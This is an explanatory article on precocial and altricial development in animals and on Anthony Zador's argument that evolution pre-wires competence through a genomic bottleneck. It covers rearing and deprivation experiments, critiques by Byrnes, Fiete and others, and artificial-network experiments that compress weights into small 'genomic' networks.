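# Precocial and altricial development, and Zador's argument that evolution pre-wires competence

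## Young born capable and young born helpless

Precocial animals, such as ducklings and foals, are born or hatch with working senses and can move about soon afterwards. Altricial animals, such as sparrow chicks and rat pups, arrive helpless, often with closed eyes, and depend on their parents for food and warmth. A blue wildebeest calf stands, on average, six minutes after birth and walks within half an hour, whereas a newborn kitten cannot see or hear.

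The zoological distinction between precocial and altricial young has entered an older argument about how much of an animal's competence is learned and how much is innate, meaning that it develops without the relevant experience. A foal has no ground to practise on before its first steps, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed to capable newborns in 2019 when he argued that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring. But ability at birth is a rather poor guide to how much is innate, because species are born at different stages of development. Experiments that withhold experience from a growing animal provide better evidence.

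Precocial and altricial development are the two ends of a continuum. The most precocial birds are the megapodes, ground-nesting birds whose chicks are independent as soon as they hatch. Parrots and songbirds are at the altricial end and hatch more or less naked with their eyes shut. Altricial development is much more common in birds. *The importance of the altricial – precocial spectrum for social complexity in mammals and birds* (Scheiber, Weiß and colleagues, 2017) cites a classification in which 8,890 of 9,993 living bird species are altricial. Mammals are harder to sort. Large species tend to bear a few precocial young after a long gestation, and small species tend to bear litters of altricial young, but bats, for instance, have small litters of helpless pups.

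The German naturalist Lorenz Oken drew the first version of the distinction in 1816, when he separated birds whose chicks soon leave the nest from birds whose chicks stay in it. Carl Jakob Sundevall, a Swedish zoologist, introduced the Latin names behind "altricial" and "precocial" in 1836. The two classifications don't fully match, since gull chicks hatch fairly well developed but stay at the nest. Humans are also hard to classify. A human baby has open eyes and working ears, like a precocial animal, but cannot move around on its own for most of a year. The twentieth-century Swiss zoologist Adolf Portmann held that a human pregnancy would have to last 21 months for the baby to reach a newborn chimpanzee's stage of development. Later writers call human helplessness at birth "secondary altriciality" because it evolved anew in a lineage of more precocial primates.

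### Brain size at birth

Discussion of the human case has relied heavily on one measure, brain size at birth as a share of adult brain size. Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2023) compiled it for 140 species of placental mammal in *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*. Most of the sample came from four orders.

| Order | Species | Mean share of adult brain size at birth | Spread |
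|---|---|---|---|
| Primates | 44 | 40–50% | Most species between 25% and 75% |
| Artiodactyls (sheep, deer and their relatives, with whales and dolphins) | 26 | 40–50% | Most species between 25% and 75% |
| Carnivorans | 21 | About 25% | Up to almost 75% |
| Rodents | 24 | About 25% | Up to almost 60% |

Human newborns have slightly under 25 per cent of their adult brain size, the lowest value of any primate in the sample. Estimates from other studies range from 20 to 30 per cent for humans and from 35 to 40 per cent for chimpanzees. Many other mammals have lower values than humans, but humans stand out for how far they have diverged from their relatives. The human branch shows the fastest evolution towards a small share at birth of any species in the sample.

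The newborn brain's share of adult brain size can fall because the newborn brain shrinks or because the adult brain grows, and Gómez-Robles and colleagues could tell which had happened in humans. They reconstructed the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees and compared the change since then with the change expected from random drift, so a ratio near 1 means nothing beyond drift is needed to explain it. Human newborn brain size and gestation length have both increased, with ratios of 1.59 and 1.66. When they plotted adult against newborn brain size across primates, humans departed from the general trend because their adult brains are larger than expected, while their newborn brains are not smaller. The low human percentage therefore mostly reflects how much the brain grows after birth, and it is little evidence that the baby's brain is underdeveloped. Gómez-Robles and colleagues warn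 that within primates the percentage is not significantly related to the stage of brain development reached at birth.

### A shared timetable

That stage can be measured more directly, because the brains of different mammals pass through much the same events in much the same order. Charvet and Finlay (2018), in *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, describe a model that places 271 events in 18 species on a single scale from 0 to 1. The events include the birth of particular classes of neuron, the first synapses in a region and the myelination of nerve tracts, which is the laying down of an insulating sheath around the fibres. Apart from a correction for a few late-forming tissues, the date of an event in a given species follows a simple equation:

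ln(days since conception) = a + b × (event score)

The intercept a rises with the species' gestation length and the slope b with its adult brain mass, so larger brains take longer to reach each successive stage. A mouse completes the whole sequence in about 30 days, and a human in about 1,000.

Birth falls at different points on this scale in different species. Some rodents are still producing neurons for the cortex when they are born, whereas primates have largely finished. Gómez-Robles and colleagues calculate that humans are born at a score of 0.695 and great apes at between 0.728 and 0.756. A human would need a pregnancy of about 321 days to be born at the apes' stage, which is about six weeks longer than the actual 275 days but far shorter than Portmann's 21 months. Of 215 events in brain development, only 13 moved from one side of birth to the other during human evolution, and most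 of those were the start of myelination in a particular structure.

Walking also follows the timetable. Adult brain mass predicts how long after conception a mammal takes its first unsupported step, with one adjustment for species that stand on the flat of the foot. Sheep and elk must run almost as soon as they are born. Charvet and Finlay report that gestation in these animals grew longer, while their walking circuits kept developing at the ordinary pace, so birth comes late in the schedule. Small precocial species such as the guinea pig need a long gestation to build a large, mature body. This is more time than their small brains require, so the brain starts developing later.

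Kalusa, Heinrich and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental Differences in Neocortex Neurogenesis and Maturation*, compared two animals of similar adult weight: the guinea pig, which is precocial, and the dwarf rabbit, which is altricial. The rabbit is born after about 30 days of gestation and the guinea pig after 63 to 70. They stained sections of cortex at successive ages and found that development followed the same order in both species but started later in the guinea pig, and that the cortex was more mature in the newborn guinea pig than in the newborn rabbit.

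A lamb is steady on its first day largely because it is born at a later stage of development. Its nervous system may also have been active before birth. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (Kliesch, 2025) cites work showing that mallard ducklings, which respond to their mother's call on hatching, acquire this sensitivity partly by hearing their own voices inside the egg. Bobwhite quail embryos that receive visual stimulation in the egg develop vision early but fail to form a preference for their mother's call by the time they hatch. In human babies, by contrast, the nervous system can have a movement pattern that the body is unable to use. A newborn held upright makes stepping movements, which vanish at about three months, when the legs have become too heavy, and return if someone lowers the legs into water.

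### Helplessness and later learning

The outside world might have more chance to shape a brain that does more of its growing after birth or hatching. This idea has long made altricial development look like a drawback that comes with intelligence. Birds give the idea some support. Altricial species hatch with relatively small brains but have relatively large ones as adults, while precocial species, whose brains do much of their growing in the egg, show the opposite pattern. In mammals, however, Scheiber and colleagues conclude that relative brain size does not seem to be related to developmental mode as such.

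There is even less evidence about learning itself. Scheiber and colleagues found only one study that compared an altricial and a precocial species on the same learning and memory task. Bengalese finches, which are altricial, learned to discriminate colours and still remembered 45 days later, while blue-breasted quail, which are precocial, learned poorly and retained nothing. This comparison is weak evidence, because both species are domesticated and they differ in many ways besides their state at hatching. Greylag geese are also precocial, yet they remember an ordered series of colours for about a year. Scheiber and colleagues also searched the literature for long-term bonds, alliances, recognition of individuals and social learning, and found examples of each in both precocial and altricial animals. They could not say whether these abilities are equally common in the two groups, because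 almost nobody has counted.

### Instinct and its critics

From the 1930s the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued that animals have instinctive movements as characteristic of their species as the shape of a bone. His best-known example, studied with Niko Tinbergen, was the greylag goose, which draws a stray egg back to her nest with the underside of her bill. If an experimenter removes the egg halfway through, she still completes the movement. To test whether a behaviour was instinctive, Lorenz reared an animal in isolation and counted whatever it could still do as unlearned.

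Daniel Lehrman, an American psychologist, attacked this reasoning in 1953 in *A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior*. He mainly objected that one must always ask what the animal was isolated from. A chick alone in a box has no other chick to copy, but it still has experience of its own body, the floor, its food and everything that happened in the egg. Lehrman drew on Zing-Yang Kuo's observations of chick embryos, in which the beating heart moves the head up and down days before hatching, and suggested that pecking might grow out of such movements. He also complained that people tend to stop inquiring once they call a behaviour "innate", when they should be studying how it develops. Lorenz partly conceded in the 1960s. He then held that animals inherit the information that fits a behaviour to its environment, and that a deprivation experiment proves only that the animal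 need not learn from the particular thing withheld.

On that narrower reading, the method is still valid and innateness is a matter of degree. An experimenter removes one kind of experience and sees what develops without it. One modern experiment removed the parents' example, another removed nearly all electrical activity in the brain, and a third removed the sight of faces.

### Rearing experiments

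The oldfield mouse of North America digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that stops just short of the surface. Its close relative the deer mouse digs one short tunnel to a nest. Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, swapped pups between parents of the two species and later gave each pup a chance to dig. Fostering had no detectable effect on their digging. Oldfield mice raised by deer mice were digging at 19 days, the earliest age tested, and 8 of 16 built the escape tunnel, compared with 22 of 53 raised by their own species. Deer mice raised by oldfield mice never built one.

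Fostering does not change the womb in which a pup developed, so a prenatal influence is still possible. The breeding results make it less likely to be the whole explanation. Metz and colleagues crossed the two species, bred the hybrids back to deer mice, and found that offspring carrying an oldfield variant in one region of the genome tended to start digging earlier and to dig longer burrows as adults. That region accounts for only 6 to 11 per cent of the variation in each measure, so most of the inheritance, whatever its extent, lies elsewhere or interacts with the environment. Both species are born helpless, so an altricial animal can evidently have an elaborate skill without learning it from its parents' example, and may even show that skill before weaning.

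Rearing does influence mate choice in the same genus, though its effect can vary with species and sex. Harvard Magazine's *Sexual imprinting and speciation in deer mice* describes an experiment in which cotton mice and white-footed mice were fostered by each other's species. The cotton mice grew up to mate with their foster species. White-footed males also preferred the species that reared them, but white-footed females preferred their own species regardless of which had reared them.

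Fostering changes what an animal sees and hears, but Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, silenced neural activity in the developing brains of zebrafish larvae. By six days of age, these larvae normally turn and swim with a moving pattern of stripes, a response that holds a fish in place in a current. Larvae raised in darkness did this almost perfectly when they first saw light, with a median of 94.9 per cent of their turns going the right way, compared with 96.7 per cent in ordinary fish.

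That left open a role for spontaneous activity, the waves of firing that pass through a young nervous system before any sensory input arrives. So the experimenters kept other embryos in tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks action potentials, the electrical pulses neurons use to signal over distance. The treatment began 36 hours after fertilisation, before spontaneous firing starts, and lasted until testing on the sixth day. Once out of the drug, the larvae made 55 per cent of their turns correctly within the first hour, 75 per cent after two hours, 89 per cent after six and 93 per cent after a day.

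Barabási and colleagues had two reasons to think that the fish were not simply learning fast during their slow recovery. First, the fish recovered in the dark, which limited what they could learn from sight. Second, recordings across the brains of three larvae showed that responsiveness to movement and preference for one direction returned together as the drug wore off, as they did in normal fish after a single hour of anaesthesia. If the circuits had been tuning themselves, neurons would have responded to any movement at first and only later come to prefer one direction.

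This is about as strong a demonstration of innate wiring as any in a vertebrate, and it answers part of Lehrman's objection, since the fish could not practise even with their own bodies. But tricaine leaves other chemical signalling between cells intact, and the behaviour is a basic one in a very young fish. The treated fish also had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders and swam less than half as often as normal ones, so some part of the swimming machinery may need activity to mature.

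The evidence on face recognition in monkeys conflicts. Adult macaques have several small regions in the temporal lobe, called face patches, that respond more to faces than to other objects. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) wore welders' masks while rearing three macaques by hand. The infants had toys, furry moving surrogates and daily play, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain, but they saw no faces. Brain scans showed weak, inconsistent or absent face patches in all three, whereas normally reared monkeys have robust ones by 200 days of age. The three monkeys did have patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, along with the orderly map of the visual field that underlies them. They also showed no special tendency to look at faces. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later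 review from the same group, the monkeys' face regions never reached normal strength, even after they began to see faces.

Arcaro and colleagues infer that a newborn monkey has the map but no template for a face, and that what the infant chooses to look at determines which parts of the map become specialised. The review *Face processing in animal models* describes earlier work that suggests otherwise. Japanese macaques that had gone several months without seeing a face still preferred to look at faces, whether monkey or human. Once they had seen the faces of one species, their preference narrowed to that species. A monkey could prefer to look at faces without having a face patch, which would reconcile the scans with the earlier result. But the two experiments also produced conflicting results about looking, and the conflict is hard to resolve because the later experiment had only three deprived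 animals.

In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, people blind from birth felt 3D-printed faces while in a brain scanner. They showed face-selective responses in the fusiform gyrus, where sighted people have a face area. This is evidence that face selectivity can develop without sight, but it may still require some experience of faces, which touch can also provide.

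Removing one kind of input while leaving others can also mislead, because the remaining inputs may take over the cortex that the missing one would have used. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one of a kitten's eyes, the open eye took over the closed eye's territory in the visual cortex, but closing both eyes left the cortex remarkably intact. Barabási and colleagues argue that much of the damage in deprivation studies comes from such competition and has been mistaken for proof that circuits need experience to form. This criticism may apply to the masked-rearing experiment, since hands stayed in view throughout. Arcaro and colleagues thought it unlikely that hands had taken over the face patches' territory, because the hand responses lay deeper in the fold of cortex than the face patches normally do, but they did not rule out competition.

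### Skills, species and machines

A single label for the whole animal doesn't fit results like these well. In *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots* (2005), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman and the biologist Jackie Chappell, who works on animal cognition, proposed that the distinction should cover individual skills as well as species. A human infant can suck at birth but takes years to master language, so it has both precocial and altricial skills. In these terms, the oldfield mouse's burrowing is close to a precocial skill, although the mouse is an altricial animal.

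Sloman and Chappell wrote partly to help resolve a dispute in robotics over whether a robot needs any knowledge when it is first switched on, or only a powerful way of learning. They thought that animals showed a wide range of workable answers. Where the environment is predictable, a designer can build in the finished competence, as evolution has for a grazing animal that must run on its first day. In an unpredictable environment, the machine would do better to build up its competences by exploring, and to reuse what it discovers in later, more complicated actions. They thought that the animals that learn most inherit specialised ways of exploring a world of solid, three-dimensional objects, and that an altricial robot would need a built-in equivalent.

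## Zador's 2019 argument and the replies to it

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argued that most of what an animal can do comes from wiring it inherits. He was disputing a view, held by many, that a baby's brain learns much as an artificial neural network does, but with a better algorithm. Most AI research by then used these networks, which are programs built from many simple connected units. Researchers usually started a network with random connections and adjusted them by training it on data.

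### Too little time to learn

Zador began with supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. One network was trained to answer questions about pictures using more than 10⁷ question-answer pairs. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need about four months to get that many answers, so children don't learn to recognise objects this way.

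The neural-network pioneers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton thought that children learn mostly from plentiful unlabelled experience. Zador accepted that no known principle rules out an unsupervised algorithm powerful enough for this. But he considered humans a misleading case, because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. Many animals function well after 10⁶ seconds of life (under twelve days), or even 10⁵ (just over one day). A colt walks within hours, and a spider is ready to hunt when it hatches. His other example, a squirrel that can leap between trees within months, fits less well, since a few months is close to 10⁷ seconds. He concluded that even an excellent unsupervised algorithm could hardly explain such early abilities by itself, and that much of these animals' behaviour must be innate.

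Counting from birth leaves out any activity in the womb, where a foal spends about eleven months, or roughly 3 × 10⁷ seconds. But Zador also gave examples of responses to predators, which animals can't learn about in the womb. Rats avoid the smell of fox urine, and mice react defensively to a looming shape, which could be a bird of prey. These cases, like that of the fostered mice, are better evidence for pre-wiring than the speed of development alone.

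### When learning pays

Zador used two imaginary species to explain why evolution would favour innate skills. Species X performs at 98 per cent of its mature level at birth. Species Y starts at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to mature. If both reach the same mature level and are otherwise equal, X will outcompete Y, because it can breed sooner and more of its young survive the first month.

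Y can outcompete X if learning makes it more capable at maturity than X can become, and if that gain outweighs the losses of the first month. This is most likely where conditions change within a single lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. Natural selection, which Zador treats as an outer loop around the inner loop of learning, should therefore produce a mix of innate and learned behavior that depends on the animal's circumstances.

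The example shows the direction of selection, but not how much any real species learns. It also omits parental care, which makes a slow start less harmful to altricial young.

### Innate scaffolding, learned content

Zador did not draw a sharp line between innate and learned behaviour. His best example of how they combine is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular spot. Place cells form a map the first time a rat pup explores an open space outside the nest, so the tendency to make such maps, which Zador calls a scaffolding, seems to be innate. The rat learns the maps themselves, since the cells come to represent new places whenever it enters a new environment.

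A rat pup is already two to three weeks old when it first explores, so other experience could already have shaped the scaffolding. Newer work reduces this uncertainty by studying grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points in a repeating triangular pattern as an animal moves. Because the pattern repeats in two directions, the joint activity of many grid cells can be plotted on the surface of a torus, or doughnut. *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026) reports that this organisation is present before young animals begin to navigate. The finding supports Zador's view of the scaffolding, though activity and sensation inside the nest might still help shape it.

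### The capacity of the genome

If so much is innate, the genome must somehow specify it. Zador calculated whether the human genome could hold a complete list of the brain's connections. He took the brain to have 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the full list needs

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

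The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four letters and carries at most two bits, so the genome can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or a little under a gigabyte. A full list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too big to fit. Zador rounds this up slightly to "at least six orders of magnitude".

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. The list records only which neurons connect, so including the strength of each synapse would take more bits. A neuron that connects mainly to its neighbours would need fewer bits per target, but even at one bit per synapse, the list would be about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

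The nematode worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome of about 100 million bits, according to Zador's lecture slides. A list of its neural connections would fit in a tiny fraction of that.

| | Human | *C. elegans* |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 302 |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | About 7,000 |
| Bits to pick out one target | About 37 | About 8 |
| Bits for the whole list | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | About 56,000 |
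| Capacity of the genome in bits | 6 × 10⁹ | About 10⁸ |
| List relative to genome | About 600,000 times larger | Less than a thousandth |

Neural wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain, as one would expect if the genome specified each connection. A mammal's genome has to encode rules for wiring the brain instead, and Zador called the resulting compression the genomic bottleneck.

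### Whether a small genome helps

Zador also suggested that the bottleneck might be an advantage because it could act as what statisticians call a regulariser, a restriction that discourages needless complexity in a model. A model with too many adjustable parts can fit its data perfectly and still predict badly. In his example, a straight line through the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 predicts that the next number is 10. A polynomial of degree four has five adjustable coefficients, so it can also fit all four numbers but predict 42.

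A small genome might restrict evolution in the same way. It has no room for the details of every connection, so it would have to encode general rules, which are more likely to work in situations the animal's ancestors never met. Zador points out that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, as if both used the same basic circuit.

Zador argues that the human genome's limited capacity may be "a feature rather than a bug", since the genome could have been much bigger. He notes that genome size varies greatly between species. The human genome is about average for a mammal, while that of the marbled lungfish is more than 40 times larger.

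This is weak support, because even if the human genome were as big as the lungfish's, it would hold about 2.4 × 10¹¹ bits, and the list of connections would still be some 15,000 times too large to fit. Adding DNA on the scale seen in other animals would therefore not have removed the bottleneck. Much of the DNA in giant genomes is also repetitive, so a genome's length is a poor measure of how many instructions it holds. And genomes may stay small for reasons unrelated to brains, such as the resources needed to copy them. Showing that compression helps would require comparing compressed and uncompressed wiring on new tasks, which researchers have since tried with artificial networks.

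### How rules could build a brain

Zador called the genome's instructions "blueprints", although his own calculation rules out a literal blueprint. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) criticize the word because each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the finished object, and a blueprint doesn't show how to build that object. It also leaves no room for the differences between genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions. They find "program" misleading too, because it suggests an explicit series of instructions. They prefer "recipe", since a recipe relies on chemistry and physics for much of the result, but think it is too vague to build a theory on.

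Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to part of a variational autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses the input into a small set of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder expands them again. If the network is trained on pictures of horses, these variables have to capture what horses have in common. The network stores each variable as a range of probable values, so the decoder can produce pictures of new horses that differ in detail. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the developing embryo is the decoder.

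The comparison helps explain why most traits depend on many genes and most genes affect many traits, since no latent variable stands for a single feature of the horse. Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge that it fails in one important respect, because an embryo has to build its own decoder as it develops. They also leave open how evolution assigns credit for a success to the parts of the genome responsible for it.

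Kerstjens and Zador (2026), in *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, treat the same problem as an engineering task. They imagine giving a computer scientist the complete wiring diagram of a brain and asking for a program that a single cell could run to build it. The program must fit into about a gigabyte and finish within about a year, and the same approach has to work for the 302 neurons of a worm and the 10¹⁰ they assume for a human. (That is a tenth of Zador's earlier figure, but the list of connections would still be tens of thousands of times too long.)

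Kerstjens and Zador add a time limit to the 2019 argument. A short program could make every axon, the long fibre that connects a neuron to other cells, search until it found the right partner, but they reject this because a blind search would take too long in a large brain. They argue that limits on storage and time push the designer towards strategies similar to those embryos use, so some features of brain development may be computational necessities rather than accidents of evolution.

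Some brain structure may need no specific genetic instructions. In *The genome offers a recipe, not a blueprint, for the brain* (2026), the MIT neuroscientist Ila Fiete compares the genome to a box of cake mix. The box contains ingredients and a few directions, and the cake's texture appears only during baking. She argues that genes likewise don't specify the border between two visual areas or the wiring between each pair of neurons, and that these emerge from simpler processes.

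Grid cells, for example, come in separate groups, or modules, each of which maps space at a different scale, and nobody knows how the modules form. According to MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, Fiete's model needs only a gradual change in the properties of cells along one dimension of the brain, plus interactions between neighbouring neurons. The simulated cells then sort themselves into modules with clear boundaries, without a genetic map of where each belongs. Modules could therefore arise by self-organisation, but confirming this would require recordings from real brains.

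If Fiete is right, the bottleneck limits how much information the rules contain but not how intricate the resulting brain can be. A lot of structure could be innate without being encoded directly in the genome.

### Finished skills or a good learner

Brains must therefore grow from compact rules, but those rules need not produce finished skills. Two of Zador's examples of short rules show the difference. One is to connect every neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which produces the wiring directly. The other is to take the rules of Go and find the network that plays it best, which produces nothing useful until after a long search. Both would pass easily through the bottleneck, so the capacity calculation can't show which kind of rule a genome contains.

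In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch. Together they make up about 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. In his view, the hypothalamus and brainstem do not learn from scratch, and are active and useful from birth. He criticizes Zador for treating the brain as a single unit and never considering that the cortex might differ radically from the brainstem in this respect.

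Byrnes says a brain region learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no better for the animal than chance. The region can still have an elaborate innate design, including its learning algorithm, its large-scale wiring and how fast its different parts learn. These give it an inductive bias, but it has no useful content until it has had something to learn from.

The smaller, built-in part supplies reflexes and drives. *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the next post in Byrnes's series, calls it the "Steering Subsystem" because it sends the learning regions signals such as reward. He suggests that squirrel and human cortexes run broadly similar algorithms but learn different things, partly because their brainstems reward different things. This subsystem can also act alone, which is useful when a behaviour matters from birth or when a single mistake would be fatal.

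Zador's example of the mouse and the looming shape fits this scheme. Byrnes places the whole response in the brainstem, where a circuit that detects an expanding dark shape connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. He argues that the genome could not wire this response through the visual cortex. The cortex may well learn to recognise such shapes, but which neurons do so varies with experience, so no genetic instruction could connect them to the escape circuit in advance.

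Byrnes's argument also makes isolation experiments harder to interpret. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but not produce one. The bird could learn to sing by trial and error, with no other bird to copy, and an observer would call the song innate. An oldfield mouse might inherit a preference for a certain kind of burrow and learn to dig it in the same way. Nobody has shown this, but a fostering experiment alone would not rule it out.

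### The evidence about the cortex

Some of Byrnes's evidence comes from newborn humans. He cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who hold that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, head or limbs at birth and gradually takes over during the first year and beyond. This fits his proposal, but human babies are born at an earlier stage of brain development than many precocial mammals, so we can infer little about a lamb's cortex from a baby's.

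Another argument starts from the similarity of cortical areas, which Zador also stressed. Vision, language and planning seem to depend on much the same kind of tissue. Byrnes thinks this is much easier to explain if the areas use one learning algorithm on different inputs than if each comes with its own finished skill.

Byrnes even uses the genome's small capacity as evidence for learning. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could determine exactly which inputs each cell receives, and he suspects that the choice among nearby inputs is random. If so, the neurons that receive the granule cells' output must learn how to use it. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of comparable cells. In vertebrates the randomness is still a conjecture, and Byrnes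 says his confidence comes mostly from how well the whole scheme explains other facts about the brain.

Counts of cell types offer more direct support. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews atlases that classify mouse brain cells by their active genes. The atlases show the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum consist largely of the same few types repeated many times. Anatomists had expected enormous variety in the cortex, and one estimate put it at 1,000 types.

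Chen and Macosko explain the pattern by the same division between learning and steering. A learning region can grow by adding copies of a standard unit, whereas each reflex or drive needs its own specialised cells. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence while the animal avoids breathing in food. The counts show where evolution has produced specialised parts, but they don't prove that the cortex begins without useful content, because the same cell types could be wired into different working circuits before birth.

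Zador and Byrnes disagree more clearly about faces. Zador treated the face area of the cortex as innate scaffolding, and suggested that the language areas might be similar. Byrnes thinks the brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces, which would give the cortex faces to learn from. His account would also fit monkeys that lack face patches but still prefer faces, though it is disputed whether they do.

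The early grid-cell maps are harder for Byrnes to explain, since grid cells are in a part of the brain that he says learns from scratch. He could answer that an orderly pattern of activity is part of the innate design and is useless to the animal until it has places to map. That answer fits his definition, but it brings his view close to Zador's account of scaffolding and content.

### Two explanations of a walking foal

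On Zador's account, a foal walks within hours of birth because wiring rules refined over many generations have already built most of the circuit it needs. Learning then improves the foal's balance and adapts its gait to the ground.

Byrnes's division implies that the brainstem and spinal cord produce a foal's first steps, while its cortex contributes little or nothing. The cortex would learn from the movements those lower circuits produce, and later help the horse cross rough ground or jump a fence.

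A newborn foal's first steps are largely innate on both accounts, so watching them cannot show which account is right. Silencing the cortex of a newborn precocial mammal would be more informative. If Byrnes is right, the animal should walk roughly as well as before. If it stumbled, its cortex must already have been doing something useful, and the experimenters would then have to find out whether the cortex had learned this in the womb.

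## Experiments with compressed, evolved and untrained networks

In a simulation, researchers can choose a network's starting connections, which they can't do in a newborn foal. Since 2019 they have done this to study how small a set of instructions can specify a working network, what a given wiring diagram can do without training, and how much experience a learner needs. Success on one of these questions is little evidence about the others.

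### A network that generates another network

Zador's capacity calculation showed that the genome's wiring rules must be compact, but not that compact rules could specify a useful circuit. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), including Zador, used pairs of artificial networks to test whether compact rules could do so. Koulakov, Shuvaev and Zador (2021) had posted an early version as a preprint.

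The larger network of each pair performs a task. Its weights, the strengths of its connections, stand for the wiring an animal has at birth. The smaller "genomic" network stands for the genome. Every neuron in the task network has a short label made of binary digits, comparable to the molecular markers on a real neuron's surface. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight between them:

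wᵢⱼ = G(bᵢ, bⱼ)

Here bᵢ and bⱼ are the labels, G is the genomic network and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from neuron i to neuron j. Running G on every pair of connected neurons produces all the weights of the task network.

Training alternates between the two networks. The task network starts with random weights and trains briefly on the task. The genomic network then learns to reproduce the resulting weights, but only roughly, because it is so small. The task network starts the next round with this rough copy. Only the genomic network passes from one round to the next, just as only the genome passes between generations. After 500 rounds, Shuvaev and colleagues measured how well a newly generated task network performed before any training on the task.

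They define compression by counting parameters, the adjustable numbers in each network:

compression ratio = parameters in the task network ÷ parameters in the genomic network

Their network for reading handwritten digits has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, which connect to 800 neurons in a middle layer. That layer therefore needs 784 × 800 = 627,200 weights. A pixel's label uses five digits for its row and five for its column, and each middle neuron has a ten-digit number. The genomic network for this layer takes those 20 digits, passes them through layers of 30 and 10 units, and gives one output. With one weight for each connection and one adjustable offset for each unit, it has

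(20 × 30 + 30) + (30 × 10 + 10) + (10 × 1 + 1) = 951 parameters,

so the compression ratio for the layer is 627,200 ÷ 951, or about 660. The ratio for the whole network is lower, because a second genomic network of the same size generates the output layer, which has only 8,000 weights. In total, 1,973 parameters replace 636,010, a ratio of 322.

### Ability before practice

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the image networks on pictures they had withheld from training. A network with random weights gets about 10 per cent right on either task.

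| Task | Compression | Correct before practice | Correct after full training, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The method also worked for the video game BeamRider, where a network compressed about 3,500-fold still played very well from its first game. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights of a digit-recognition network, its accuracy fell to chance, so the skill depended on how the weights were arranged. The shuffled network still learned much faster than an ordinary random one, so some of the benefit of an inherited start can come just from having weights of suitable sizes.

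These results bear on what a genome can encode because they show that a description hundreds of times smaller than a network can contain a nearly finished skill. The human brain would require far more compression, which co-author Alexei Koulakov puts at 400,000-fold in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*. He says that technology cannot yet match it. The experiments' ratios also leave out some of what the designers supplied, including the arrangement of the layers and labels such as pixel coordinates. An embryo has to produce its own markers.

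Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure is Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic. What the task network learns feeds directly into the genomic network, as if animals' offspring inherited what their parents had learned. The experiment therefore shows that compact descriptions of skilled networks exist, but not that natural selection could find them.

Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, argue that a few tables of which cell types connect to which can summarise most of the cortex's wiring. These tables are small enough to search with gradient-free optimisation, which tries out variants without calculating how each parameter should change. This is closer to natural selection than gradient-based training is, and they call it a first step towards modelling how circuits evolve. They also point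 out that neurons of one type in one area can project to different distant areas, so a table of broad types misses some structure.

### Repeated modules

A genome could also save space by reusing one set of instructions. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks from copies of a single module and gave them two memory tasks on a stream of zeros and ones. In the parity task, the network reports whether the sum of the last n digits is odd or even. In the delayed matching task, it reports whether the newest digit matches an earlier one. Both tasks become harder as n grows.

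Hamidi and colleagues first trained one module of 20 to 80 neurons to do the task for n = 2. They then froze its internal wiring and added a copy to handle n = 3, another for n = 4, and so on. Such a frozen network is called a reservoir, and a simple trainable layer reads the answer from its activity. The links from each module to the next can't be copied, so the researchers compared training every link directly with training a small genomic network to generate them.

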